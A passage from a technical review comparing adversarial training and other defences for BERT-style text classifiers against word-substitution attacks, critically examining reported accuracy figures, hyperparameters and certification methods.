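Wang and Lin list the default settings in TextDefender, the software that Li and colleagues released. The step size is 0.03, the number of steps is 5 and s is 0.05, so no shift can have a norm above 0.05 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.20. The default norm limit is 1, so the projection never changes the shift. Even with 30 steps, the maximum norm would be 0.95. Wang and Lin's 2025 benchmark used these defaults, so its "FreeLB" has no effective norm limit and differs from FreeLB++ mainly in taking fewer steps.

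The bound also helps to explain an experiment in which Li and colleagues varied the norm limit on AG News. The table gives percentages.

| Norm limit | PGD, clean | PGD, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-Attack | FreeLB, clean | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 31.5 | 95.4 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
| 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 45.1 | 95.5 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |
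| none | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

Under TextFooler, FreeLB's accuracy rises from 30.5% to 45.8% when the limit on the embedding shift is raised from 0.01 to 1. If the experiment used the default step size, a single step of 0.03 exceeds the limit of 0.01. The projection cuts the shift back to the limit, and the remaining steps can change its direction but not lengthen it. With a limit of 1, the shift can grow over all five steps to 0.20, about twenty times the lower limit. Raising the limit further has no effect, which is why the last two rows are identical.

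FreeLB's 15-point gain under TextFooler is much too large to be sampling error. Under BERT-Attack, however, larger shifts do not improve FreeLB's accuracy, which is 43.6% at the smallest limit and 42.5% at the largest. Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy under attack increases with the norm, but their FreeLB results support this only under TextFooler. PGD's accuracy improves under both attacks, with nearly all of the gain between 0.01 and 0.1.

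Li and colleagues report that PGD with a limit of 1 has an accuracy of 45.2% under TextFooler and an attack success rate of 55.3%. One of these figures must be wrong, because together they imply a clean accuracy of 45.2/0.447, or 101%. If the success rate is correct, the accuracy under attack is about 42.6%, and raising the limit above 0.1 does not improve PGD's accuracy under TextFooler.

Part of FreeLB++'s lead over FreeLB may only reflect a badly set baseline. Li and colleagues, citing Zhu and colleagues for a value of 0.01, say that researchers usually set the limit very low. But Zhu and colleagues used 0.01 for only one of the GLUE tasks, a small set of pronoun puzzles. For the others they used between 0.15 and 0.6, with 0.6 for SST-2. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) follows the original settings and also keeps FreeLB's limit between 0.15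 and 0.6. In Li and colleagues' main comparison, FreeLB's 31.6% is close to the result for a limit of 0.01, so they probably ran it with a much tighter limit than its designers recommended. However, Zhu and colleagues chose their settings for RoBERTa, whose embeddings may differ in scale from BERT's.

Li and colleagues then removed the projection and varied the number of steps. Clean accuracy was highest at 5 steps for both FreeLB++ and PGD without a limit. Accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and 10 for PGD, then declined. They suggest that very large shifts turn a text into something unlike the original, and that training on too many such inputs makes the classifier worse at its ordinary task. For the main comparison, they used 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB. FreeLB++ reached 51.5% accuracy under TextFooler on AG News.

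FreeLB++ may tolerate more steps than PGD because it averages over the whole path. If every step has size 0.03 and points the same way, PGD with 10 steps trains on a shift of norm 0.30, while FreeLB++ with 30 steps trains on shifts from 0 to 0.87, which average 0.44. FreeLB++ then takes three times as many steps, but its average shift is only about 1.5 times as large.

### Fast Adversarial Training

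If the size of the shift matters most, many small steps may be unnecessary. Yang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 IMDB reviews by comparing the shift from a single gradient step with the shift from several. More than 90% of the numbers in the two shifts had the same sign, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They concluded that the additional steps were redundant for BERT. Their method, Fast Adversarial Training, takes one step:

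δ = δ⁰ + ε·g/‖g‖

Here ε is the length of the step, not a limit on the norm. It is set to 0.2, so one step goes further than five steps of 0.03, which cover at most 0.15.

Fast Adversarial Training also changes the starting point δ⁰. In a text's shift, 77% to 97% of the numbers kept the same sign from one pass through the training data to the next. The method therefore takes the signs of the numbers in δ⁰ from the previous pass and draws their sizes at random. TAVAT also reuses earlier shifts, but it stores them by word rather than by text.

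With a single step, Yang and colleagues could run 30 passes through the data in about the time that PGD with five steps takes for 10. They attacked 800 texts from each dataset with TextAttack's default settings. The table gives accuracy under attack. Flooding-X, the strongest earlier method in most of these tests, is a form of regularisation that keeps the training loss from falling to zero.

| Defence | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextBugger | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | AG News, TextBugger |
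|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 20.3% | 48.7% | 20.5% | 6.5% | 42.7% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 26.3% | 21.3% | 52.3% | 37.2% | 32.8% | 58.2% |
| Flooding-X | 40.5% | 32.3% | 62.3% | 42.4% | 27.4% | 62.2% |
| Fast, random start | 67.3% | 49.8% | 70.4% | 60.8% | 48.6% | 65.9% |
| Fast, start from previous pass | 70.8% | 55.1% | 75.0% | 62.3% | 48.0% | 63.6% |

With Fast Adversarial Training, clean accuracy stayed at 95.0% on IMDB and rose from 94.9% to 95.1% on AG News. The method improved results under both TextFooler and BERT-Attack, unlike the larger shifts in FreeLB.

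The AG News results do not support Yang and colleagues' claim that the new starting point is crucial. It added 1.5 points there under TextFooler but lost 0.6 and 2.3 points under the other two attacks, and these differences are all small for a sample of 800. The IMDB gains of 3.5 to 5.3 points are more convincing. A random start already gives most of the improvement over earlier methods.

The size of that improvement is uncertain because the results for no defence, PGD and Flooding-X come from a 2022 paper. There, PGD adds 1.8 points on IMDB under TextFooler, while Li and colleagues found that it added 15.7. A better-tuned PGD might therefore have come closer to the new method. PGD was also trained for only 10 passes through the data. Yang and colleagues found that the robustness of their own models rose quickly early in training and levelled off only around 30 passes, then fell slightly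 on IMDB, which they attribute to overfitting. They did not train PGD for 30 passes, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the single step and how much from longer training.

The Fast Adversarial Training study does not compare its method with FreeLB++, the closest competitor. On AG News, where the two methods' studies report similar accuracy for undefended BERT under TextFooler, Fast Adversarial Training reaches 62.3% accuracy under that attack and FreeLB++ reaches 51.5%. The studies set different limits on the attack, so this gap suggests an advantage for Fast Adversarial Training, the newer method, but does not establish one.

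Yang and colleagues also tried GBDA, an attack that has access to the model's weights and uses gradients to find adversarial texts. Undefended BERT kept 0.4% accuracy on both IMDB and AG News. Fast Adversarial Training raised this to 46.8% on IMDB and 26.5% on AG News, while Flooding-X reached 40.0% and 16.3%. On AG News, the defended model gets far fewer texts right under GBDA than under TextFooler.

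The best step length was 0.2. Clean accuracy hardly changed between 0.1 and 0.4 but fell with longer steps, and accuracy under TextFooler dropped well below its peak as the step approached 1.0. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that shifts can be too large or too small.

Keeping the shifts the same for several passes also saves time. Updating them on every second pass cuts training time by a quarter and lowers accuracy under TextFooler from 70.8% to 68.8% on IMDB and from 62.3% to 60.4% on AG News. Updating them on every third pass lowers it further, to 64.0% on IMDB but only to 60.1% on AG News.

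### Later layers and larger models

In *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024) argue that word embeddings are the wrong layer to perturb in models like BERT. They start from the observation that adversarial training makes image classifiers much more robust but less accurate on clean images, whereas in BERT-like models it adds less robustness and often improves clean accuracy.

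Their explanation is that the effect of training on shifted inputs depends on whether those inputs leave the region that real data occupy within a layer's vectors. A shift will probably leave this region if the data vary in only a few directions, and training on such inputs improves robustness. When the data vary in many directions, the shifted input probably still resembles ordinary data, and training on it mainly improves clean accuracy. In BERT and RoBERTa, they found that shifts of the embeddings tended to stay inside the region, while shifts in later layers left it more often.

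Their method, SMAAT, therefore shifts the last layer's input. This also takes little compute, because the gradient passes through only one layer. For BERT, they report robustness gains of 8.6% on AG News and 15.7% on IMDB. The results of Li and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that embedding shifts had seemed weak because they were too small. Both explanations could be partly right.

More recent work on this kind of training has largely moved to generative language models, and aims to make them resist prompts that elicit harmful output. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) credits a 2024 method with considerably better robustness to text attacks, using a small fraction of the computation needed to search over words during training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, a 2025 method that adds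 some attacks on real text to the embedding shifts with a similar running time, and proposes a new variant called WARDEN. These results are not evidence about accuracy on AG News or IMDB, because the task and the attacks are different.

*SecPO* (2026) reports a less favourable result for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes. It trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ten trainable embeddings inserted into each example, using six combinations of position and number of steps. Attacks then succeeded in 2.2% to 7.0% of cases, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed set of attack texts. The remaining experiments in *SecPO* use attacks made of real text, partly because of this result and partly because real attackers can submit only text.

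## Training on altered texts: adversarial examples and ordinary augmentation

Training on altered texts avoids the mismatch between shifted embeddings and real words, because every added example is a text that an attacker could submit. It is hard to produce enough useful texts with reasonable resources.

### Three procedures

The simplest form of adversarial data augmentation attacks the training set once. Researchers fine-tune a classifier, attack it on each training text, give each altered text the label of the original, and train a new classifier on the original and altered texts together. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) calls this offline augmentation and contrasts it with online augmentation, where the attack runs during training against the current classifier. In the paper's online version, half of each batch is original texts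 and half is newly attacked ones.

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, write the objective as

min_θ E [ L(θ, x, y) + α L(θ, A(θ, x, y), y) ]

where x is the original text and A(θ, x, y) the altered one that the attack produces against the weights θ. The number α sets how much the altered texts count. In one-off augmentation, A depends on the weights of the first classifier and stays fixed while the second one learns. Suppose the attack fooled the first classifier by replacing "great" with "smashing". The second classifier learns that "smashing" is positive, but it may have a new weakness, such as "tremendous", that no training text exposes. Regenerating the texts gives the attack a chance to find it.

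Ordinary augmentation replaces random words with synonyms, deletes words, or uses back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back. It usually takes much less computation than running an attack, but the new texts do not target the classifier's weaknesses.

### How many variants a text has

If a text has m words and each has n possible replacements, the text has (n + 1)^m variants, including the original, because each word can also stay as it is. With 50 replacements per word, an AG News item of 44 words has about 10⁷⁵ variants and an IMDB review of 208 words about 10³⁵⁵.

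Stricter rules reduce these numbers but leave far too many variants of long texts. Ivgi and Berant allowed only synonyms that suited the context, about 3.6 for each of 97 replaceable words in an average IMDB review. They estimate that such a review has 2 × 10⁶⁴ variants and that an average SST-2 text has 28. Both estimates appear to omit their rule that an attack may change at most 10% of the words. With that rule, the review has about 10³⁷ variants. The average SST-2 text in their count has nine words, so the rule allows one swap and leaves six or seven altered versions.

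Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, attribute the weak results of one-off augmentation to this problem. In their tests with BERT, such augmentation raised accuracy under TextFooler from 3.0% to 9.0% on SST-2, but only from 1.6% to 3.1% on IMDB. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, found gains of 13.9 points on SST-2 and 3.9 on IMDB. Adding more altered texts per review cannot keep up with the number of possible variants. Without a cap on changes, one extra replaceable word with 3.6 synonyms multiplies that number by 4.6, so doubling the altered texts does not make up for even one such word.

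However, training need not cover every variant, because all 10⁶⁴ versions of the average review are combinations of about 350 single swaps, many of which recur in other reviews. If each swap changed the classifier's score by a fixed amount, learning 350 effects would be enough to predict every combination. In BERT, the effect of a word depends on its neighbours, but small samples still help a great deal. When Ivgi and Berant added eight randomly altered versions of each IMDB review to the training data, accuracy under attack rose from 41.2% to 60.9%.

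Covering a large share of a text's variants isn't enough either. Twelve random versions of an average SST-2 text include at least a third of its variants, but training on them raised accuracy under attack only from 80.5% to 84.2%, compared with 91.5% on clean text. A classifier that had seen every variant of its training texts would still have to generalise to the variants of new texts.

### Attacking once or throughout training

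Ivgi and Berant provide the most direct comparison of the procedures. They fine-tuned BERT and counted a test text as withstanding attack only if TextFooler and their own attack, BFF, each failed within 2,000 queries. BFF (best-first search over a factorized graph) keeps a list of partly altered texts and can return to an earlier one when its current path stops helping, whereas a greedy search cannot undo a swap. Their rules for swaps seem to have kept most labels valid. Graduate students correctly labelled 96% of the IMDB reviews that BFF had altered, compared with 98% of the originals, although the sample was only 50 reviews.

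The table gives percentages, with training time as a multiple of ordinary fine-tuning.

| Training | IMDB, clean | IMDB, under attack | SST-2, under attack | Training time, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.4 | 41.2 | 80.5 | 1 |
| 1 random version per text | 93.5 | 50.3 | 83.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 random versions per text | 93.8 | 60.9 | 83.3 | 8.0 |
| 12 random versions per text | 93.7 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 11.5 |
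| TextFooler, one-off | 93.4 | 49.0 | 83.5 | 56.1 |
| BFF, one-off | 93.7 | 54.3 | 84.6 | 60.0 |
| TextFooler, online | 93.8 | 67.4 | 84.0 | 58.0 |
| BFF, online | 94.2 | 78.9 | 85.3 | 270.7 |
| FreeLB | 93.9 | 62.5 | 82.1 | 1.8 |

On IMDB, online augmentation with TextFooler took about as long as one-off augmentation and gave 18.4 points higher accuracy under attack. With BFF, online augmentation gave 24.6 points higher accuracy under attack than one-off augmentation but took more than four times as long. These are single runs on 1,000 reviews, but both gaps are far larger than sampling error.

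Adding eight versions of each review with random synonyms gave better results than either one-off attack and took about a seventh of the computation. Part of that advantage comes from training on more texts, since the one-off attacks added only one version of each review. With one random version per review, accuracy was 50.3%, between the two one-off results. The attacks' computationally heavy search therefore added little in this test, and perhaps nothing with TextFooler.

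Ivgi and Berant write that search-based methods dramatically outperform FreeLB. On IMDB this is true of online augmentation, but FreeLB beat both one-off attacks and every random sample while less than doubling the training time. For that dataset they ran FreeLB without a norm limit, taking four steps of 0.2 from a start of up to 0.2, so its shifts could reach a norm of 1.0, five times the maximum under TextDefender's defaults.

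FreeLB also had no access to the attacker's synonyms. All the other defences in the table used the same synonym dictionary and filters as the test attacks to produce their altered texts. This violates the condition that Li and colleagues set for a fair comparison, so the gains from text augmentation are probably inflated relative to those from embedding-space training. The gains on SST-2 are small throughout, partly because an attack that may change only one or two words leaves little for a defence to recover.

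Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, also generated new adversarial texts for every batch. They used a geometric attack that can process many texts in parallel, then tested BERT against TextFooler. On AG News, the attack success rate fell from 87.6% to 25.1%, and clean accuracy rose from 94.2% to 94.4%. On IMDB, the success rate fell only from 99.0% to 75.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 92.0%. These figures imply accuracy under attack of about 71% on AG News and 23% on IMDB. The coverage problem could explain the weaker result on IMDB's long reviews, but a long review also gives the attacker more words to try.

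### A2T: a cheaper attack for training

The amount of computation online augmentation needs depends mainly on how the attack searches. Xu, He and colleagues (2023) count how many classifier runs several searches need in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*. For a 44-word text with 50 replacements per word, ranking the words by trying every replacement takes up to 2,200 runs, more than three times as many as the greedy search then needs to replace 13 words. Ranking the words by gradient takes only one forward and one backward pass.

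A2T (Attacking to Training), the method of Yoo and Qi, uses this gradient ranking. It works as follows.

1. Fine-tune the classifier on the original texts for one pass through the data.
2. Shuffle the training set and take the first text. Compute the loss and trace it back to the word embeddings. The importance of word i is I(xᵢ) = ‖∇L‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient with respect to that word's embedding. For a word in several pieces, average over the pieces.
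3. Starting with the most important word, try its nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings, which A2T looks up in advance and stores. Reject replacements that are a different part of speech or make the text too dissimilar to the original. A small DistilBERT model checks the similarity, using a tenth of the memory of the encoder in TextFooler.
4. If the label flips, keep the altered text with its original label. If the attack fails, discard the attempt. Continue with further texts until the altered ones equal 20% of the training set, or until there are no texts left to attack.
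5. Train on the original and altered texts together for one pass, with equal weight on both losses. Then return to step 2 with the updated classifier. A2T makes three such passes.

A2T generates new adversarial examples before each pass through the training data, not for each batch, because running the attack and the training together would need too much memory on one GPU. It therefore updates its examples less often than Ivgi and Berant's online method, but more often than one-off augmentation.

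On IMDB, A2T raised BERT's clean accuracy from 93.97% to 94.49%. The success rate of its own attack fell from 42.9% to 12.7%, which implies that accuracy under that attack rose from about 54% to 82%. The initial 42.9% is low because A2T's similarity rules are strict. TextFooler succeeded on 85.0% of texts against the same undefended model.

Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5,988 seconds with A2T and 17,268 with TextFooler. Giving TextFooler A2T's gradient ranking cut its time to 8,760 seconds, so the ranking accounts for about three-quarters of the saving. Training with A2T is still slow. Yoo and Qi trained on 20,000 reviews, and the first adversarial pass needs 4,000 successful attacks. If 42.9% of attempts succeed, about 9,300 reviews must be attacked, which would take more than 15 hours at six seconds each without parallel processing. Successful attacks become rarer in later passes. At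 a success rate of 12.7%, attacking the whole training set would yield only about 2,500 altered texts.

Yoo and Qi varied the share of the training set they attacked from 0% to 100% and got the most robust model at 20%. This supports the argument that the classifier does not need to be trained on most variants.

The source of the replacements matters more. When they came from BERT's predictions, clean accuracy fell to 93.05%, and the success rate of A2T's standard attack fell only to 34.5%. Yoo and Qi suggest that such replacements often change a text's meaning. If they also change its correct label, training on the altered text teaches the classifier to make mistakes.

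A classifier can do well on a fixed set of altered texts and still be vulnerable to new attacks. Yoo and Qi's A2T-trained BERT correctly classified 94.0% of 1,000 IMDB texts that TextFooler had altered to fool an undefended BERT, but a new TextFooler attack on the A2T model succeeded on 66.0% of texts. Si and colleagues found a larger gap in a model with no defence. They retrained BERT, changing only the random seed, and it correctly classified 76.6% of an old set of IMDB texts altered by TextFooler. When they ran TextFooler again on the retrained model, the model's accuracy was 1.6%.

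### MixADA: interpolating between examples

Si and colleagues tried to increase coverage without running more attacks. Their method, MixADA (also called AMDA), adds adversarial texts once and then blends random pairs from the enlarged training set:

x̂ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ŷ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are BERT's internal vectors for two examples, yᵢ and yⱼ are their labels written as lists of probabilities, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 drawn at random from a beta distribution. Either example may be an original or an adversarial text.

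Suppose an original positive review has the vector (2, −1), an adversarial version of a negative review has (0, 3), and λ is 0.7. The blend is

0.7 × (2, −1) + 0.3 × (0, 3) = (1.4, 0.2)

and its label is 70% positive and 30% negative. If the pair instead consists of a positive review and its own adversarial version, the blend lies between them and its label remains 100% positive. As *Adapters Mixup* (2024) points out, the extreme weights for such a pair give ordinary training on one side and training on adversarial examples alone on the other.

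The training loss is the usual loss on the real texts plus a term that measures how far the predicted probabilities for the blends are from the blended labels. The blending happens in layer 7, 9 or 12 of BERT, chosen at random. One version blends only the vector at the classification marker, and the other blends the vectors of all the word pieces.

Si and colleagues ran new attacks on every defended model. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler.

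| Training | SST-2, BERT | IMDB, BERT | IMDB, RoBERTa | AG News, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3.0% | 1.6% | 6.4% | 25.5% |
| One-off augmentation | 9.0% | 3.1% | 12.5% | 44.6% |
| Blending alone, marker vector | 4.6% | 2.7% | 22.3% | 22.6% |
| MixADA, marker vector | 17.4% | 17.4% | 49.2% | 51.3% |
| MixADA, all vectors | 13.2% | 4.5% | 51.8% | 56.3% |

Both versions of MixADA beat one-off augmentation in all four columns, but for BERT on IMDB, the margin for the version that blends all vectors is too small to be convincing on 488 reviews. The two versions differ a lot in that column. Clean accuracy changed little in most cases, and for BERT on SST-2 it rose from 91.3% to 92.2% when MixADA blended the marker vector.

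Blending may improve robustness for reasons other than better coverage. Most of the points it produces between texts correspond to no real variant, and for RoBERTa on IMDB, blending only the original reviews helped more than adding adversarial ones. Blended labels also train the classifier to be less confident, which can hinder an attack's search without removing the adversarial examples.

### Friendly augmentation

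Training on altered texts can also harm a classifier if the alterations are too large. Zhu, Gu and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 using only adversarial texts, each with its original label. The classifier learned these almost perfectly, but its accuracy on unaltered test sentences was about 15%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

A sentiment classifier that is wrong 85% of the time has learned to link sentiment cues to the opposite labels. This is probably because an attack on a positive sentence adds cues that the first classifier treats as negative. A new classifier trained only on such sentences can learn that these cues mean "positive", and then misclassify ordinary text.

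Their remedy is to undo the attack's last word change. The attack stops as soon as the classifier's label flips, so restoring that word normally brings back the correct label. Zhu, Gu and colleagues call the result a friendly adversarial example. Training on friendly examples alone gave about 93% accuracy on unaltered sentences.

The benefit is much smaller when the original texts stay in the training set, as they do in practice. The table gives results on SST-2 under the TextBugger attack. The single-step method shifts the embeddings once, and FreeLB++ uses 30 steps.

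| Added texts | Embedding shifts | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 92.4% | 38.5% |
| Adversarial | none | 92.2% | 42.0% |
| Friendly | none | 92.7% | 44.4% |
| None | single step | 92.5% | 39.6% |
| Adversarial | single step | 91.3% | 42.7% |
| Friendly | single step | 92.8% | 49.0% |
| None | FreeLB++ | 93.4% | 47.4% |
| Adversarial | FreeLB++ | 90.9% | 51.5% |
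| Friendly | FreeLB++ | 92.7% | 53.8% |

Without embedding shifts, models trained on friendly texts were 2.4 points more accurate under attack than those trained on adversarial texts, a difference within sampling error for 872 sentences. Their 6.3-point lead with a single step of embedding shift is more convincing. Zhu, Gu and colleagues reason that friendly texts already lie close to the decision boundary, so a small shift is enough to reach it.

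The combination is called geometry-aware adversarial training. On IMDB, the single-step version reached 58.3% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 50.2% for FreeLB++ with 50 steps and 34.6% for one-off augmentation. It needs only one attack on the training set because the friendly texts can be reused. However, the decision boundary moves during training, so texts that start near it may not stay near it.

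### Ordinary augmentation on its own

Replacing words with random synonyms works best among the methods that use no attack. In Ivgi and Berant's tests, it gained 9 to 20 points on IMDB and about 3 on SST-2. Accuracy on IMDB stopped improving between 8 and 12 versions per text, so adding more random samples is unlikely to match online augmentation. The gains also depend on sampling from the same synonyms that the attacker will use.

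Ordinary augmentation protects classifiers less than adversarial training does. Yoo and Qi tested back-translation and SSMBA, which hides some words and has a language model replace them. On IMDB, the A2T attack's success rate against BERT fell from 42.9% to 33.1% with back-translation and 29.5% with SSMBA. A2T training lowered it to 12.7%. Clean accuracy hardly changed. On a smaller set of film-review sentences, back-translation lowered the success rate only from 20.9% to 19.2%, and SSMBA left it at 21.1%.

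Meng and colleagues instead used back-translation before fine-tuning, training BERT to give a text and its back-translated version similar vectors. This lowered TextFooler's success rate by only 3.0 points on AG News, to 84.6%, and by 2.4 points on IMDB, to 96.6%. Back-translation rewords a text in a translator's usual phrasing, which seldom includes the odd near-synonyms that TextFooler looks for.

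## Synonym sets, random masking, regularisation and input cleaning

Augmentation trains the classifier on a sample of the replacements an attacker might try. Most of the other defences don't need adversarial texts, but several assume that the defender knows which synonyms the attacker will use, and some multiply the computation needed to classify a text.

### Training on mixtures of synonyms

DNE and ASCC start from a synonym set and treat the embeddings of a word and its synonyms as the corners of a region. Any weighted average of the corners lies inside this region, as long as no weight is negative and the weights add up to one. Suppose "great" has the embedding (2, 0), "fine" has (0, 2) and "superb" has (4, 2). With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mixture is

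0.5 × (2, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 2) + 0.2 × (4, 2) = (1.8, 1.0)

The classifier trains on such mixtures, each with the original text's label. If it classifies every point in the region correctly, including the corners, no listed swap can cause an error.

DNE (Dirichlet Neighbourhood Ensemble, 2020) draws the weights at random during training, and at inference it averages the classifier's output over several mixtures of the same text. ASCC (2021) searches for the weights that raise the loss most, much as PGD searches for a harmful shift. The region extends only towards the listed replacements and stops at them, whereas PGD's norm limit allows shifts in any direction.

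However, the region covers very little else. For a word with eight synonyms, it has nine corners and at most eight dimensions. The embedding space has 768, so the embedding of a replacement missing from the list will almost certainly lie outside the region.

Li and colleagues tested DNE and ASCC with different synonym lists for the defender and the attacker. On AG News under TextFooler, DNE reached 28.7% accuracy and ASCC 28.2%, compared with 19.1% without a defence. FreeLB, which needs no synonym list, reached 31.6%. On IMDB, DNE reached 28.0% and ASCC 19.4%, compared with 10.3% without a defence, but ASCC also lowered clean accuracy from 92.1% to 87.8%. Li and colleagues attribute DNE's poor results mainly to the mismatch between the two lists.

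### Averaging over random copies

SAFER and RanMASK are forms of randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's outputs for many altered copies of a text. To make the copies, SAFER replaces words with random synonyms, and RanMASK hides random words. Both methods also train the classifier on texts altered in the same way, because it would otherwise do badly on them.

If "great", "fine" and "superb" share one synonym list and "film" and "movie" share another, SAFER draws its copies of "a great film" from six possible versions. If an attacker replaces "great" with "superb", the copies still come from the same six versions, so the average output stays the same apart from sampling noise. If the attacker instead uses "smashing", which has a different synonym list, the copies come from different versions and the average can change.

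RanMASK needs no list. In Li and colleagues' main test on AG News, it hid 90% of the words, which leaves about 4 of the 44 words in an average item. Suppose an attacker has changed 4 words. The share of copies that show none of them is

C(40, 4) / C(44, 4) = 0.67

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. Two-thirds of the copies therefore look exactly as they would have without the attack. If RanMASK hides only 5% of the words, or about two, every copy shows at least two of the changed ones.

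The test results agree with this calculation. With 5% of the words hidden, accuracy on AG News under TextFooler was 21.5%, barely above the undefended 19.1%. Hiding 90% raised it to 37.9% but lowered clean accuracy from 94.5% to 91.7%. This loss is probably so small because a few words are often enough to tell a sports report from a business report. Accuracy would fall much more on short film-review sentences, where a single adjective may decide the label.

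SAFER did less well than RanMASK on AG News, with 31.8% accuracy under TextFooler, but much better on IMDB, with 39.5% compared with 22.0%.

### What a certificate guarantees

SAFER and RanMASK can also provide a certificate, which is a proof that no permitted change to a particular text will alter its label. As a formula,

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x)

where f is the classifier, x the text and S(x) the set of all texts that an attacker can reach by permitted changes. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that have a certificate and the correct label. An attack that stays within S(x) cannot push accuracy below this figure, however clever its search.

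The word counts above give a simple certificate for RanMASK. If a third of the copies show at least one of the four changed words, the attack can change at most a third of the votes. If 90% of the copies vote for Sports, at least 57% will still do so after any four words are changed, and Sports keeps its majority. The proof works only if at least about 83% of the copies agree.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker changes more words. With seven changed words, fewer than half of the copies are unaffected, so this argument proves nothing even if all the copies agree. Li and colleagues allowed attacks to change 13 words in an item of this length. In practice, the defender classifies only a sample of the possible copies, so the guarantee holds only with a high probability, which the defender chooses.

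This certificate covers replacement by any word, including words that reverse the meaning. Replacing one word of "a great film" with its opposite should change the label, so a classifier certified against that change would mislabel the new sentence. A certificate based on synonym lists avoids this problem if the lists are good, but it doesn't cover swaps outside them. Li and colleagues point out that every certified method in their survey except RanMASK assumes the defender knows how the attacker generates synonyms.

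The proof also requires a limit on how much one copy can affect the result, which votes and probabilities provide but raw scores do not. Li and colleagues averaged raw scores because voting obstructs the attack's search, which would have made the comparison unfair. Their figures for SAFER and RanMASK are therefore accuracies under particular attacks and are not certified.

Interval bound propagation certifies a prediction without random copies. It computes the lowest and highest value that each number in the network can take when every word may be replaced by any of its listed synonyms. For example, if an embedding number lies between 0.2 and 0.5 and the next layer multiplies it by −2, the result lies between −1.0 and −0.4. If the lowest possible score of the correct label is above the highest possible score of every other label, no combination of listed swaps can change the prediction.

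These ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the method often fails to prove robustness that the classifier has. Training the network to keep the ranges narrow reduces its clean accuracy. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, a recurrent network trained this way had 77.6% clean accuracy on IMDB, compared with 89.1% after ordinary training. Interval methods also need a separate calculation for each kind of layer, whereas random copies work with any classifier.

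### Flooding and label smoothing

Ordinary fine-tuning keeps lowering the loss even after the classifier gets nearly all the training texts right, mostly by making it more confident. Flooding prevents this by replacing the loss L with

|L − b| + b

where b is a chosen level. With b at 0.1, a loss of 0.5 stays at 0.5, but a loss of 0.04 becomes |0.04 − 0.1| + 0.1 = 0.16. If the ordinary loss falls further, to 0.03, the flooded loss rises to 0.17. Below the level b, each training step therefore pushes the ordinary loss back up. A loss of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 90% for the correct label, so the classifier hovers around that confidence on its training texts and does not approach 100%.

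Label smoothing limits confidence by changing the labels. It takes a share α of the probability from the correct label and spreads it evenly over all K labels, so that

target for the correct label = 1 − α + α/K

With α at 0.1, label smoothing sets the target probability of the correct label to 95% for a dataset with two labels, such as SST-2, and 92.5% for AG News, which has four. With two labels, predicting 95% gives a loss of 0.20 and predicting 99.9% gives 0.35, so label smoothing penalises overconfidence on each text, whereas flooding acts only on the average loss of a batch.

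Neither method requires knowledge of the attack or slows inference, but their results vary widely. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 and attacked it on the whole test set. The table gives percentages. Flooding-X is a 2022 version of flooding, and ALS is a 2023 version of label smoothing that accounts for adversarial changes.

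| Training | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.1 | 6.3 | 30.4 | 13.8 |
| Flooding-X | 91.8 | 4.1 | 27.6 | 12.6 |
| ALS | 91.3 | 18.1 | 42.4 | 22.2 |

ALS gained 8 to 12 points under the three attacks, far more than sampling error on 1,821 sentences. Flooding-X was slightly worse than no defence under all three, although it gained 16 points under TextFooler in the IMDB figures that Yang and colleagues reproduced. The choice of checkpoint may explain part of this difference.

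Lower confidence alone does not make a classifier more robust. Dividing all its scores by the same number above 1 makes every prediction less confident but changes no predicted label, so every adversarial example still works. A regularisation method helps only if it makes a word swap change the scores less, relative to the gap between the labels' scores.

### Limiting how far an input can move the output

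The growth-bound method, the main contribution of *Bridging Robustness and Generalization*, tries to reduce the effect of a swap directly. A growth bound matrix M contains one number for each pair of an output i and an input j. This number, M_ij, is at least as large as the steepest slope of output i with respect to input j, whatever the input. Training minimises

(1 − β) L + β Σ M_ij

where L is the usual loss and β sets how much weight the bounds receive. The matrix also limits what a shift of the input can do. If each input number x_j changes by δ_j, then

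|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|

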